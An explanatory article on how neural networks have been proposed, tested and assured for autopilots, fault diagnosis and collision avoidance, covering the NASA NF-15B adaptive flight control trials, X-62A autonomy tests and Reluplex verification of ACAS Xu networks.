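# Neural networks in autopilots, steering, brake diagnosis and fault detection, and the assurance demanded of them

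## What do these neural networks do, and what does assurance mean?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which engineers set by training it on examples instead of writing rules. Since the late 1980s, engineers have proposed using neural networks to fly aircraft, find faults in aircraft and engines, steer road vehicles and diagnose truck brakes. A mistake in any of these jobs can injure people, so regulators and buyers ask for assurance, which is evidence and argument, open to independent review, that a system is safe enough for its stated use. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets the rules that apply to it.

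Some of these uses exist only as an entry in a book, some have been tested, and some are approved and in service. Published lists of neural network applications tend not to distinguish between these stages.

### Where the application lists come from

Several of the lists can be traced to one review. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) sponsored a survey of the field from October 1987 to February 1988, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) is the final report. Researchers described 77 applications to the survey's panels, which picked out 11 as typical of the state of the art. None of those 11 flew an aircraft, steered a car or diagnosed a brake. Only four of the 77 had become fielded systems: a program that assessed loan risks, a monitor for a light-bulb production line, a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of 100 words, and a single-neuron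 device that stabilised voice signals on long-distance telephone lines.

Howard Demuth and Mark Beale cite that study in their user's guide to the *Neural Network Toolbox*, a software package for MATLAB, and add their own, longer list of applications "mentioned in the literature". The aerospace entries include high-performance aircraft autopilots, aircraft control systems and the detection of faults in aircraft components. The automotive entries include an automatic guidance system for cars, and the transportation entries include truck brake diagnosis. They give no reference, maker, vehicle or test result for these entries, so a reader can conclude that someone had written about a neural network for truck brakes, but not that one was ever installed in a truck.

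The aerospace and automotive entries reappear almost word for word in *Neural Systems and Applications*, a chapter of a later textbook on computational intelligence. This repetition adds no evidence, though it can look like confirmation. Copied lists can also overstate a system's status. Demuth and Beale count a sonar classifier among the commercial applications in the DARPA study, but MIT Lincoln Laboratory did not include it among the four fielded systems.

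Robert Sass of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, who summarised the study for his colleagues, was fairly enthusiastic about the technology but still called it "a solution in search of a few good problems" (*Neural Networks*, 1990). Some better evidence followed. The Office of Naval Research's *Science to Applications* (1995) describes a network that monitored helicopter transmissions, and reports the first successful neural network diagnosis of a previously unknown fault in an operational Navy aircraft. This result from a real machine is much stronger evidence than an entry in a list. However, a single success does not establish the rate of false alarms or missed detections, and it is not an approval.

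### How a network computes and learns

The basic unit of a neural network, called a neuron, multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a number called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. With inputs p₁ and p₂, weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b, the sum is n = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + b. A common choice for the function is the sigmoid, a = 1/(1 + e⁻ⁿ), which converts any sum to a number between 0 and 1. If the inputs are 0.8 and 0.3, the weights 2 and −1 and the bias −0.5, then n = 0.8 and the output a is about 0.69.

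Suppose the correct answer for this example is 1. Training compares the output with that target and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. One step of the usual method, with a step size of 1 on half the squared error, moves the weights to about 2.05 and −0.98 and the bias to −0.43, which raises the output to 0.71. Engineers repeat this over many examples. They also connect neurons in layers, with the outputs of one layer becoming the inputs of the next. Without a nonlinear function, these layers would be equivalent to a single linear formula. Demuth and Beale note that two layers, a sigmoid one followed by a linear one, can approximate any function with a finite number of discontinuities as closely as desired. Suitable weights therefore exist, but training on a particular set of examples may not find them.

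Engineers can stop training before the network goes into use. The weights of this "frozen" network stay fixed, so the same input always gives the same output. (If the network has internal memory, "the same input" means the same sequence of inputs from the same starting state.) In online learning, by contrast, the weights keep changing while the system operates. The older literature uses "online" more loosely. In the Toolbox guide, "on line" training means adjusting the weights after each example instead of after a whole batch, which an engineer can do in a laboratory before freezing the network.

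The difference matters for assurance because a frozen network stays the same after it is tested, while a network that learns online may have different weights a month later. The loan-risk program in the DARPA study kept training on the successes and failures of loan officers. A lender can tolerate a bad update for a while, but an aircraft close to the ground has much less margin for one.

### Four roles, and who can correct a mistake

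To judge a network's safety, an engineer needs to know its error rate, how its output is used, and whether a person or another device has time to intervene.

In a *controlling* role, the network's output moves the machine. The DARPA study describes a robot at Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, that slid a fork into pallets lying at irregular angles on a conveyor. Infrared sensors on the fork fed a network that produced the movement command. A human operator trained it by guiding the fork into place by hand, and as few as seven teaching points were enough for it to reach the pallet from any starting position. The robot worked in a closed loop, meaning that its outputs changed the inputs it received next, so a wrong command would leave the next one starting from a worse position. Later commands may bring the fork back. If they do not, the error has to be corrected by a person with a stop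 control or by a run-time monitor, a separate component that checks the system during operation and can switch to a backup. In a vehicle there is little time to do this, since a car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second.

An *advising* network makes a recommendation and leaves the action to a person. Wiggins, Engquist and Looper (1992), in *Neural Network Applications*, describe one that examined data from a gamma-ray scanner for airline luggage and flagged bags likely to contain plastic explosive. In operational testing at JFK airport, it detected 98% of the explosives, the same as a conventional statistical classifier, but had a false alarm rate of 7.8% compared with the classifier's 11.6%. Staff searched flagged bags by hand, so 10,000 harmless bags would lead to 780 searches instead of 1,160. These searches could correct false alarms but not missed explosives, because staff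 had no reason to open a bag the network hadn't flagged. Sass records that the device met the specifications of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and was on sale by 1990. Those specifications covered security equipment on the ground, so they are no precedent for networks used in flight.

*Perceiving* means turning raw sensor data into a description for another program or a person to use. The sonar classifier, for example, had 60 inputs describing the strength of an echo at different frequencies, and two outputs, "rock" and "cylinder", with the cylinder representing a mine. After about 30,000 training trials on 104 patterns, it classified 90% of another 104 correctly. If the network labels a mine as a rock, whoever plots the ship's course has the wrong information, and will notice only if another sensor or an experienced operator disagrees. The network also had no output for anything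 else on the sea bed, so neither label would have fitted an echo from a wreck, which would have been an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the training data.

A *diagnosing* network looks for faults in equipment. Marko, Feldkamp and Puskorius, whose work Wiggins and colleagues review, tried to identify seven major engine faults from data that a car's engine controller sent over a two-wire link. A neural network was right in 90% of cases, and a simpler decision-tree method in 92%. After a false alarm, a healthy engine goes to the workshop, where a mechanic can discover the mistake before replacing anything. A missed detection leaves the fault in place until another symptom appears. Correction can take hours or days without harm if the fault develops slowly, but not if it is sudden. Human diagnosticians could not interpret the two-wire data, so a mechanic who doubted the network would have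 had to inspect the engine or take other measurements.

The same trained network can have different roles depending on where its output goes. A classifier that detects lane markings performs perception if its output is displayed on a screen, but becomes part of a control loop if that output goes straight to the steering.

### How much assurance, and the one-in-a-billion target

The physicist Richard Feynman addressed the DARPA panels and asked what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew that, and how well other techniques would do the same job. Safety regulation concentrates on the second question and requires a fuller answer as the possible harm grows.

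For large aeroplanes, the FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (30 August 2024) sorts failure conditions into classes by their effect. It describes one acceptable way to comply with the regulations and is not itself legally binding. Aviation engineers use guidelines from the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE to assign each class a development assurance level (DAL), a grade of required rigour from A to E.

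| Failure condition | Effect | Usual DAL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too burdened to be relied on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the crew | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload, possibly injuries | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slight rise in workload | D |
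| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | E |

The FAA wants catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable", which it defines as not expected to happen even once while any aeroplane of that type is still flying. The usual figure is an average probability of no more than 1 × 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour. Sassofia (2024), a training firm, traces this figure to a target of 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) per flight hour for catastrophic failures from all of an aeroplane's systems together. Nobody can check that total until every system has been analysed, so the rule-makers arbitrarily assumed about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions per aeroplane and gave each an equal share. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the same derivation, but both are secondary accounts of the regulators' reasoning.

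A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. A fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours. A failure condition at the limit would have roughly a 9% chance of occurring at least once in that fleet's life, which is consistent with the FAA's wording. Testing alone can hardly demonstrate such a low rate.

The FAA also requires designers to assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic. An aeroplane that relied on one network's output to avoid a catastrophe, with no backup, would break this rule regardless of the network's test results.

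The circular also separates failures from errors. A failure is an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended, such as a valve cracking. An error may be a mistake in the requirements, the design or the implementation. Software does not wear out, and a mistake in it produces the same wrong result every time the same conditions occur. Likewise, a frozen network that misreads an image will misread an identical image again. Engineers therefore address such mistakes through development assurance, which the FAA defines as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that errors have been identified and corrected. A higher DAL calls for more of this work and more independent checking.

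Road vehicles have a comparable grade, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from the standard ISO 26262. ASIL A is the least demanding and ASIL D the most, the reverse of aviation, where A is the most demanding. The grade for a hazard depends on how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm. Unwanted full steering at motorway speed scores high on all three.

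### Why trained weights are hard to trace

Development assurance has long relied on traceability. For example, a written requirement might be that an aeroplane must sound a warning if it descends below a certain height with its wheels up. A programmer implements this in a few lines of code that compare the height with a limit and check the position of the landing gear. A reviewer can trace the requirement to those lines, and trace any line back to the requirement it serves. This reveals any code that should not be there because it serves no requirement, and any requirement that has not been implemented.

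Suppose a network must report whether a camera image of 100 × 100 pixels shows a runway. If its first layer has 100 neurons, that layer contains a million weights. A reviewer cannot match a single weight, say 0.037, to a requirement such as detecting runway edges or painted numbers, because it contributes a little to the result for almost every image and its effect depends on all the others. Uwe Krogmann, an engineer lecturing for AGARD, NATO's aerospace research advisory group, explained in the group's *Artificial Neural Network Approaches in Guidance and Control* (1991) that such networks are "not programmed but trained", and that their knowledge lies in the pattern and strength of the connections. The code that multiplies and adds is short, and a reviewer can trace it in the ordinary way, but the weights determine the behaviour that matters for safety.

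Code coverage is also little use as a measure of how well a neural network has been tested. Engineers check that their tests of conventional code run every line and branch, because an untested branch may hide a mistake. But a simple runway network runs the same multiplications for every image, so engineers can exercise all its code with one photograph and learn almost nothing about how it will handle the next.

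In effect, the training examples now specify much of what the network must do. If they include no snow-covered runways, the network may miss such runways, and reading the code will not reveal the omission. A reviewer has to check which airports, seasons, times of day and approach angles the images cover, and who decided whether each one showed a runway.

Engineers accept this difficulty because networks are most attractive where nobody can write down the rules. In the car engine study, experienced diagnosticians could recognise faults from a fuller set of 60 signals, but could not explain their method well enough for anyone to build a rule-based program. The DARPA study gives the example of a system for finding a cat in a backyard. In a conventional design, people must analyse the images and devise an algorithm, then start again if the target becomes a mouse. A network needs only new training,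 though the study's members doubted that this would save as much effort as it seemed to, because nobody knew how training time would grow on large problems. Training also replaces the human analysis that an assurance reviewer would normally read.

The problem is worse for some networks than for others. An engineer can inspect a single neuron with a handful of weights, like the telephone device, much as they would any other formula. According to Sass, the loan-risk system could give reasons for turning an applicant down, based on an analysis of its networks' internal mechanisms. Such an explanation helps someone dispute a decision after it is made, but it does not show beforehand that the network will meet a requirement for every runway it may encounter. If the weights keep changing in service, the explanation may no longer describe the network that makes the next decision.

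## What happened when neural networks were put into aircraft flight controls?

NASA has flown neural networks whose weights changed in flight, although such networks are the hardest kind to check in advance. It did so because conventional flight control systems are designed for an undamaged aircraft. Their designers start from a mathematical model of the aircraft, calculate how far each control surface must move to produce a given pitch or roll, and choose gains, numbers that set how strongly the controller responds to an error. The designers may schedule the gains to vary with speed and altitude, but not with damage.

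An F-15 fighter gets most of its pitch and roll control from its stabilators, the two movable surfaces at the tail. If one sticks, a pitch command produces half the expected pitching moment and also rolls the aircraft, according to Burken, Hanson and colleagues in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*. The controller's model of the aircraft is then wrong, and if that model is fixed, the controller will repeat the error on every command. An adaptive controller changes its own settings in flight to reduce such errors, and a neural network is one way of doing this.

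### The X-15 accident of 1967

Engineers tried adaptive control long before they added neural networks to it. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968, and one of the three built, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, explains that the MH-96 measured oscillation in its own output at the frequencies where instability was likely to appear. A fixed rule lowered the gains if there were signs of instability and raised them otherwise, which kept them close to the highest values the aircraft could tolerate. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with conventional controllers.

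On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline. A minute after launch, electrical arcing from an onboard experiment disturbed the aircraft's systems, and about three minutes later Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

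Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to structural loads from this oscillation, and think Adams would probably have prevented it by disengaging the MH-96 adaptive controller when he switched to manual control. They also blame the untested experimental equipment, a confusing cockpit display and ground controllers who did not abort the flight. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only aerospace flight accident to have killed a crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

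Dydek and colleagues simulated the accident as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. When they replaced the MH-96 with a controller based on later theory, the simulated aircraft completed the manoeuvre. They concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with the newer controller. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because the simulation represented the pilot by a simple control loop and did not reproduce his excessive wing-rocking or his recovery from the spin.

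### How a network corrects a flight controller

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System flew on the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, describe the version that flew in 2006, which worked in four steps:

1. The pilot moves the stick, and a reference model calculates how an aircraft with good handling would respond. In roll, this is a simple lag. With a time constant of a quarter of a second, the reference roll rate reaches 63% of the commanded value in that time.
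2. Model inversion converts the desired acceleration into control surface positions. A model normally predicts acceleration from the positions of the surfaces, and here the controller solves simplified versions of the same equations in the other direction.
3. The controller compares the aircraft's measured response with the reference to obtain the tracking error. Conventional feedback then adds a correction based on the error, its accumulated total and its rate of change.
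4. The network adds a further correction, which should cancel whatever error the wrong model is causing.

The network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, U = W₁B₁ + W₂B₂ + …, where each B is an input, such as a pitch command or a sensor reading, and each W is a weight. Burken and colleagues give the rule for changing the weights, which for a single weight is:

Ẇ = −G(ZB + L|Z|W)

Ẇ is the rate at which the weight changes. Z is the learning signal, calculated from the tracking error. G is the adaptation gain, which sets the speed of learning, and L is a small constant that pulls the weight back towards zero so that it does not grow indefinitely.

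Suppose the left stabilator has jammed, so that raising the nose also rolls the aircraft. The roll network has an input B of 0.5 from the pitch command, and the weight W on that input is 0.2. The pilot has not asked for any roll, but the aircraft is rolling at 4 degrees per second. If Z is simply the reference rate minus the measured rate, then Z = −4. With G = 0.5 and L = 0.1, the weight changes at a rate of

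Ẇ = −0.5 × (−4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 × 0.2) = 0.96 per second.

One computing frame on the NF-15B lasted 0.0125 seconds, so after one frame the weight is 0.212 and the network's output has risen from 0.100 to 0.106. In this example the controller subtracts that output from the roll command, so the larger output opposes the unwanted roll slightly more. If the error and the pitch command stayed the same for one second, the weight would reach about 1.07.

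The networks on the NF-15B were tiny by current standards. In 2006 the roll network had six inputs, the pitch network seven and the yaw network ten. The designers left out products of inputs to limit the number of weights, so each network was a weighted sum of its inputs. *Adaptive Control Lectures* (2024) gives an update rule of much the same form for a roll controller that uses no neural network.

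### What a Lyapunov argument proves

Engineers justify such rules with a Lyapunov argument. They define an energy-like quantity V that measures how far the system is from where it should be, then show that V falls whenever the system strays too far.

For the single weight above, let W* be the unknown weight that would cancel the modelling error exactly, and let K be the strength of the ordinary feedback. The error then changes at the rate Ż = −KZ + (W − W*)B. A suitable choice is

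V = ½Z² + (W − W*)²/(2G).

If L is zero, substituting the update rule cancels the terms containing B and leaves V̇ = −KZ², so V can never increase. With L included, V still falls whenever |Z| is greater than LW*²/(4K), and also whenever the weight is further from W* than W* is from zero (as long as the error is not zero). The error and the weight therefore both stay within bounds.

A bound may still be too loose to be useful. With K = 2, W* = 4 and the earlier values of G and L, V falls whenever the error exceeds 0.2 degrees per second. But if the weight and the error both start at zero, the argument only guarantees that the error stays below about 5.7 degrees per second, which could be far too much for a pilot flying close to another aircraft.

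The result also assumes that the modelling error is a fixed multiple of the network's input and that the control surfaces carry out the controller's commands without delay. A real surface can reach its position or rate limit, and the network may then keep learning from an error it cannot correct. The design by Dydek and colleagues handles known position limits by calculating how much of the error those limits cause and learning only from the rest.

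The first NF-15B controller had high gains and handled simulated failures well, but Bomben and colleagues report that it did not sufficiently suppress interactions with the aircraft's structural vibration. When they reduced the gains, the aircraft handled failures less well and depended more on the neural network.

The equations also leave out the pilot, who reacts to the aircraft's motion and so forms a second feedback loop. Burken and colleagues note that a Lyapunov proof guaranteed that error and weights would stay bounded in the type of controller used on the NF-15B. The NF-15B's controller later showed a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's motion and make it worse.

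### What the test flights found

Boeing had already flown a learning network on the X-36, a remotely piloted tailless aircraft built at 28% scale. NASA records two flights in December 1998 with RESTORE, software meant to compensate for damaged or faulty control surfaces, and says the flights proved the approach was viable. Two flights without a pilot on board could show little about reliability or how the aircraft would feel to someone sitting in it.

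The first generation of NASA's system on the NF-15B estimated the aircraft's aerodynamic properties during flight for a control law to use. The second generation's neural networks added corrections directly to the commands. A NASA fact sheet describes both generations as using online learning, although some accounts contrast a pre-trained first generation with a second that learned.

In 2006 two test pilots flew the second generation with two kinds of simulated failure. In the first, software changed the feedback to the canards, the small surfaces ahead of the wing, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch. In the second, software locked the left stabilator at its trim position (its normal setting for steady flight) or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. The pilots rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Scores of 1 to 3 are Level 1, 4 to 6 are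 Level 2 and 7 to 9 are Level 3. The project aimed to improve handling by one level when a failure was present.

The network helped with some of the canard failures. In formation flight with the most severe failure, Pilot A's score for holding position precisely improved from 3 to 2 and Pilot B's from 4 to 2, but Pilot B's score for moving quickly into position worsened from 3 to 4. The failure was also milder in flight than in the simulator, so the network had less to correct.

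The locked stabilator was harder. These are the scores that Bomben and colleagues report for holding position precisely in formation:

| Left stabilator locked at | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trim position | 5 on one flight, 3 on the next | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 sideways |
| 2° from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 sideways |
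| 4° from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 sideways |

Pilot B never gave a better score in this task with the network on, and twice gave a 7. Pilot A's results at the trim position show how hard it was to measure any benefit. He first scored the failure 5 without the network, but an unrelated fault in a control channel ended the flight before he could try it with the network. On the next flight he gave a 3 both with and without the network. Bomben and colleagues count the change from 5 to 3 as a marked improvement, but the scores from the second flight alone show none. They also acknowledge that the pilots grew used to the failures by practising on milder ones first, and suggest bringing in guest pilots who had not.

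Results were mixed in a second task, in which the pilots kept a gun sight on a turning F-18. With the stabilator locked at trim, Pilot A's score for bringing the sight onto the target improved from 5 to 3, which met the goal of a one-level improvement, but he noticed a tendency to oscillate that he had not felt with the network off. With the stabilator locked 2 degrees from trim, Pilot B's score for holding the sight steady in pitch worsened from 2.5 to 6.

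Learning also took time. In one formation flight, Pilot A felt the handling improve after about 30 seconds, and the recorded weights had changed significantly by then. A crew can wait that long at 20,000 feet, but perhaps not when about to land.

### Why adaptation caused oscillation

Burken and colleagues traced the oscillation to the network's inputs, which included the output of the ordinary feedback loop. The controller calculated that output from the same tracking error as the learning signal, so Z and B in the update rule usually had the same sign, and the weight tended to grow in one direction. The network was in effect turning up the gain instead of learning what the jammed surface was doing.

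Signals also took four to five frames, or about 50 to 62 milliseconds, to travel between the network's computer and the flight computer. With a high gain and a delay, a correction can arrive after the aircraft has begun to swing back. The oscillation then produced more error, and the weight grew even faster. The MH-96 similarly tended to oscillate when its gains were near their maximum.

NASA's engineers responded with a revised version, Gen2a. They removed the troublesome input, slowed learning during aggressive manoeuvres and made unused weights decay. They also changed the dead zones, the thresholds below which errors do not trigger learning. Dead zones keep the network from continually adapting to a healthy aircraft. In the earlier version, each input had its own threshold, and one blocked nearly all the information a roll weight needed.

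With the stabilator locked at trim, the average score for holding position in formation was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the 2006 networks and 3 with Gen2a. The largest error in roll rate during a banking manoeuvre fell from about 14 degrees per second without adaptation to 7 with Gen2a. These results are good evidence that the engineers had understood the fault, but weaker evidence about failures they had not studied, because they had redesigned the controller after examining this type of failure, and Burken and colleagues themselves call for more pilot ratings. Bomben and colleagues had made a similar point about the 2006 design, writing that the amount of tuning it needed "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

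### How NASA made the flights safe enough to attempt

NASA cleared the network for flight as experimental software, on the assumption that it might fail. It ran on a single computer, while the aircraft's normal control laws ran on a separate system with four redundant channels. The engineers limited the size of the weights and added a run-time monitor called a floating limiter, which checked the network's commands against a moving window.

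Inside the window, the network could change its command at any speed. The window could also drift slowly, which allowed a large but gradual correction for a jammed surface. If a command pushed against the edge, the limiter slowed it down, and if the command stayed there too long, the research system disengaged. Crossing a fixed outer boundary caused immediate disengagement. The limiter caused no unnecessary disengagements in normal flying, but it switched the system off a few times during aggressive manoeuvres. Some compromise is unavoidable, because severe damage may call for the large, fast command that a limiter would treat as a malfunction.

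The pilots could disengage the system themselves in three ways. Engaging it could take as many as 14 switch and button presses, and the control room checked each selection. The team flew between 15,000 and 35,000 feet, at speeds from 275 knots to Mach 0.95, but collected handling scores only at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. It tried mild failures before severe ones. It ruled out locking the stabilator more than 4 degrees from trim, because the aircraft could have lurched if control had suddenly reverted to the normal laws.

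Unusual combinations of surface positions can also overload the structure. The engineers wanted to run a model of these loads on the aircraft as a safety monitor, but it needed too much memory. Instead, they chose manoeuvres with predicted loads of no more than 70% of the design limit and monitored the loads from the ground. Most stayed below 70%, but aileron loads reached 84% a few times. The team had to correct the model after some flights, so an onboard version would have started with the wrong limits.

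Verification of the networks themselves was less complete. The pilot could select about 450 configurations, but the team tested only a small subset. When Boeing ran the software on real flight computers connected to a simulated aircraft, pilots found that some cockpit functions did not match the specification. The project accepted these discrepancies rather than spend its limited resources fixing them. That may be reasonable for a research aircraft flown by test pilots, but it would be hard to defend for an airliner.

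NASA had expected the flights to prove the process for testing online-learning networks as well as the networks' performance. The engineers often had to tune the design in a piloted simulator because the usual linear models were not enough. Linear analysis can examine a controller at one set of gains, but a learning controller's gains may change within seconds. In a 2009 presentation of their results, Burken and colleagues listed "How can we certify a Neural Network?" among the general problems and warned that they would not answer all of them.

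### Learned agents on the X-62A

More recently, the US Air Force has used the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, to test autonomy software, including AI agents that choose and fly manoeuvres. In the earlier NF-15B flights, the network only adjusted how the aircraft responded while a person flew it. Officials describe the X-62A agents as AI or machine learning, which are broader terms than neural networks.

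*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes experimental software that receives the aircraft's state and issues pitch-rate and roll-rate commands, which a Lockheed Martin module converts into movements of the control surfaces. The software can therefore steer the aircraft without replacing the control law closest to the surfaces. It also appears to learn mainly on the ground. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) described training the software in simulation, flying it, and updating it from flight data within hours. The NF-15B's network weights, by contrast, changed from one fraction of a second to the next.

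Trimble reports in *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* that software from four companies flew on the X-62A during a 17-hour period in early December 2022. Within a year of installing the agents, the teams had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Edwards Air Force Base. These flights included the first dogfights between an AI-flown F-16 and one flown by a person, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* announced in April 2024. According to AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the aircraft first practised defensive manoeuvres, then flew nose-to-nose engagements, coming within 2,000 feet of each other.

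In later tests, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School flew agents designed to evade missiles. Lockheed Martin, which developed the agents, says in *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* that they directly controlled the aircraft during more than 100 test points and that their behaviour carried over well from simulation. In April 2026, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to complete 27 intercepts of a T-38 training aircraft over eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). The use of a live sensor partly answers the criticism in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that VISTA did not use real-world sensors and had not faced uncooperative opponents. DefenseScoop does not give the number of attempted intercepts, so the success rate cannot be calculated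 from its report.

FlightGlobal reports that a safety pilot is always on board when the X-62A flies autonomously and that, according to DARPA, its two safety pilots never had to intervene in the dogfight trials. This is encouraging, but it is limited evidence about rare failures. Even if all 21 flights had passed without an intervention, the true intervention rate could be as high as about 13% per flight at 95% confidence.

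*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a proposed test, explains that experiments stay inside a reduced part of the F-16's flight envelope, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover. If a test breaks a safety limit, an automatic "safety trip" turns off the experimental controller and restores normal F-16 handling. The official quoted by AFRL said the trips made it possible to fly a revised agent within hours. The case for safety therefore rests largely on the trips and the pilot, and much less on knowing how each new agent will behave.

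In a programme update quoted by DefenseScoop (2024), the Department of Defense said the team had developed ways of training and testing agents for compliance with safety rules "in advance of formal verification methods". Such methods use mathematical proofs that cover every input in a stated set. Tests of the protection around the agents have continued. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, a safety filter completed all 14 of its test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, but a person was flying, not an AI agent. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the Air Force also tested stricter safety rules for autonomous software in April 2026, but gives no results.

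### Civil autopilots

All of these flights were research or military tests, and none amounts to approval of a neural network for a civil autopilot. They do not show whether any civil autopilot in approved service has a network in its control law. Answering that would require approval records and manufacturers' descriptions of their control laws. A product's use of "AI" would not be enough, since the network might be used for perception or advice rather than control.

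## Can a neural network for collision avoidance be proved correct?

NASA's flight control networks were hard to check because their weights changed in flight and nobody could list in advance all the damage they might have to handle. Collision avoidance is a better candidate for formal verification, or mathematical proof, because engineers can freeze the network's weights, the network needs only a few numbers as input, and a table of correct answers already exists. Researchers have proved several properties of such networks, but a proof about one output is weak evidence that two aircraft will stay apart.

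### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

Large commercial aircraft carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. Its intended successor, ACAS X, includes ACAS Xa, a direct replacement that advises pilots to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft that also advises turns.

The designers of ACAS X model an encounter as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states (where the aircraft are and how they are moving), the advisories available in each state, and the probability of each possible next state. A computer solves the process before any flight by working backwards from the end of the encounter. It gives every advisory in every state a score that combines the advisory's immediate penalty with the expected penalty from what may follow.

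In a made-up example, a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an instruction to turn carries a penalty of 5. If flying straight on has a 1% risk of collision, its expected penalty is 100. If turning lowers the risk to 0.1%, its expected penalty is 5 + 10 = 15, so turning is the better advisory.

The scores go into a table. About once a second during flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the best score. The standardised versions of ACAS X use tables, not neural networks. The neural version is research, meant mainly to save memory.

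*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), gives the sizes as of August 2026. The raw solution takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The horizontal table still exceeds 2 GB after being shrunk by a factor of about 180, while the latest versions of one current flight management computer have 512 MB of memory.

### The network version

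In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied an early ACAS Xu prototype that replaced a 2 GB table with 45 small networks that approximate it and together take up less than 3 MB. Seven numbers describe an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers allowed nine values for the time and five for the previous advisory, and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five numbers as inputs.

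Each network has 300 neurons in six hidden layers and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The lowest score is best, although some later versions reverse this.

Suppose another aircraft is 300 feet away at the same altitude, about 17 degrees to the left of the nose, and flying in the opposite direction. Both are flying at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), and the last advisory was "clear of conflict".

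1. The aircraft have no vertical separation left, so the time is zero. This value and the previous advisory select one of the 45 networks.
2. The system feeds in the distance (300 feet), the bearing (0.3 radians), the relative heading (−3.14 radians) and the two speeds.
3. Each neuron in the first hidden layer calculates a weighted sum and applies a function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The results pass through the other layers in the same way, and the output layer produces the five scores.
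4. "Strong right" has the lowest score, so the system advises a right turn of 3 degrees per second.

Katz and colleagues proved that "strong right" has the lowest score for every state in a region that includes this one, so the result of the last step can be known without running the network. Tests cannot prove this, because a network's inputs vary continuously and a mistake could lie between any two tested inputs. Engineers had previously run collision avoidance logic through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but even that many would leave such gaps.

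### How Reluplex proves a property

A ReLU is convenient for proofs because it is linear in each of two cases. If its input is positive, it is "active" and outputs its input. Otherwise, it is "inactive" and outputs zero.

For example, take a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 3 and the output y = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2). To prove that y never exceeds 1, it is enough to check four cases:

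| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Values of x | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Active | Inactive | 1 to 2 | x − 1, so at most 1 |
| Active | Active | 2 to 3 | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | None | This case cannot occur |

These four cases cover infinitely many inputs, but each additional ReLU doubles the number of cases, and 300 ReLUs give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

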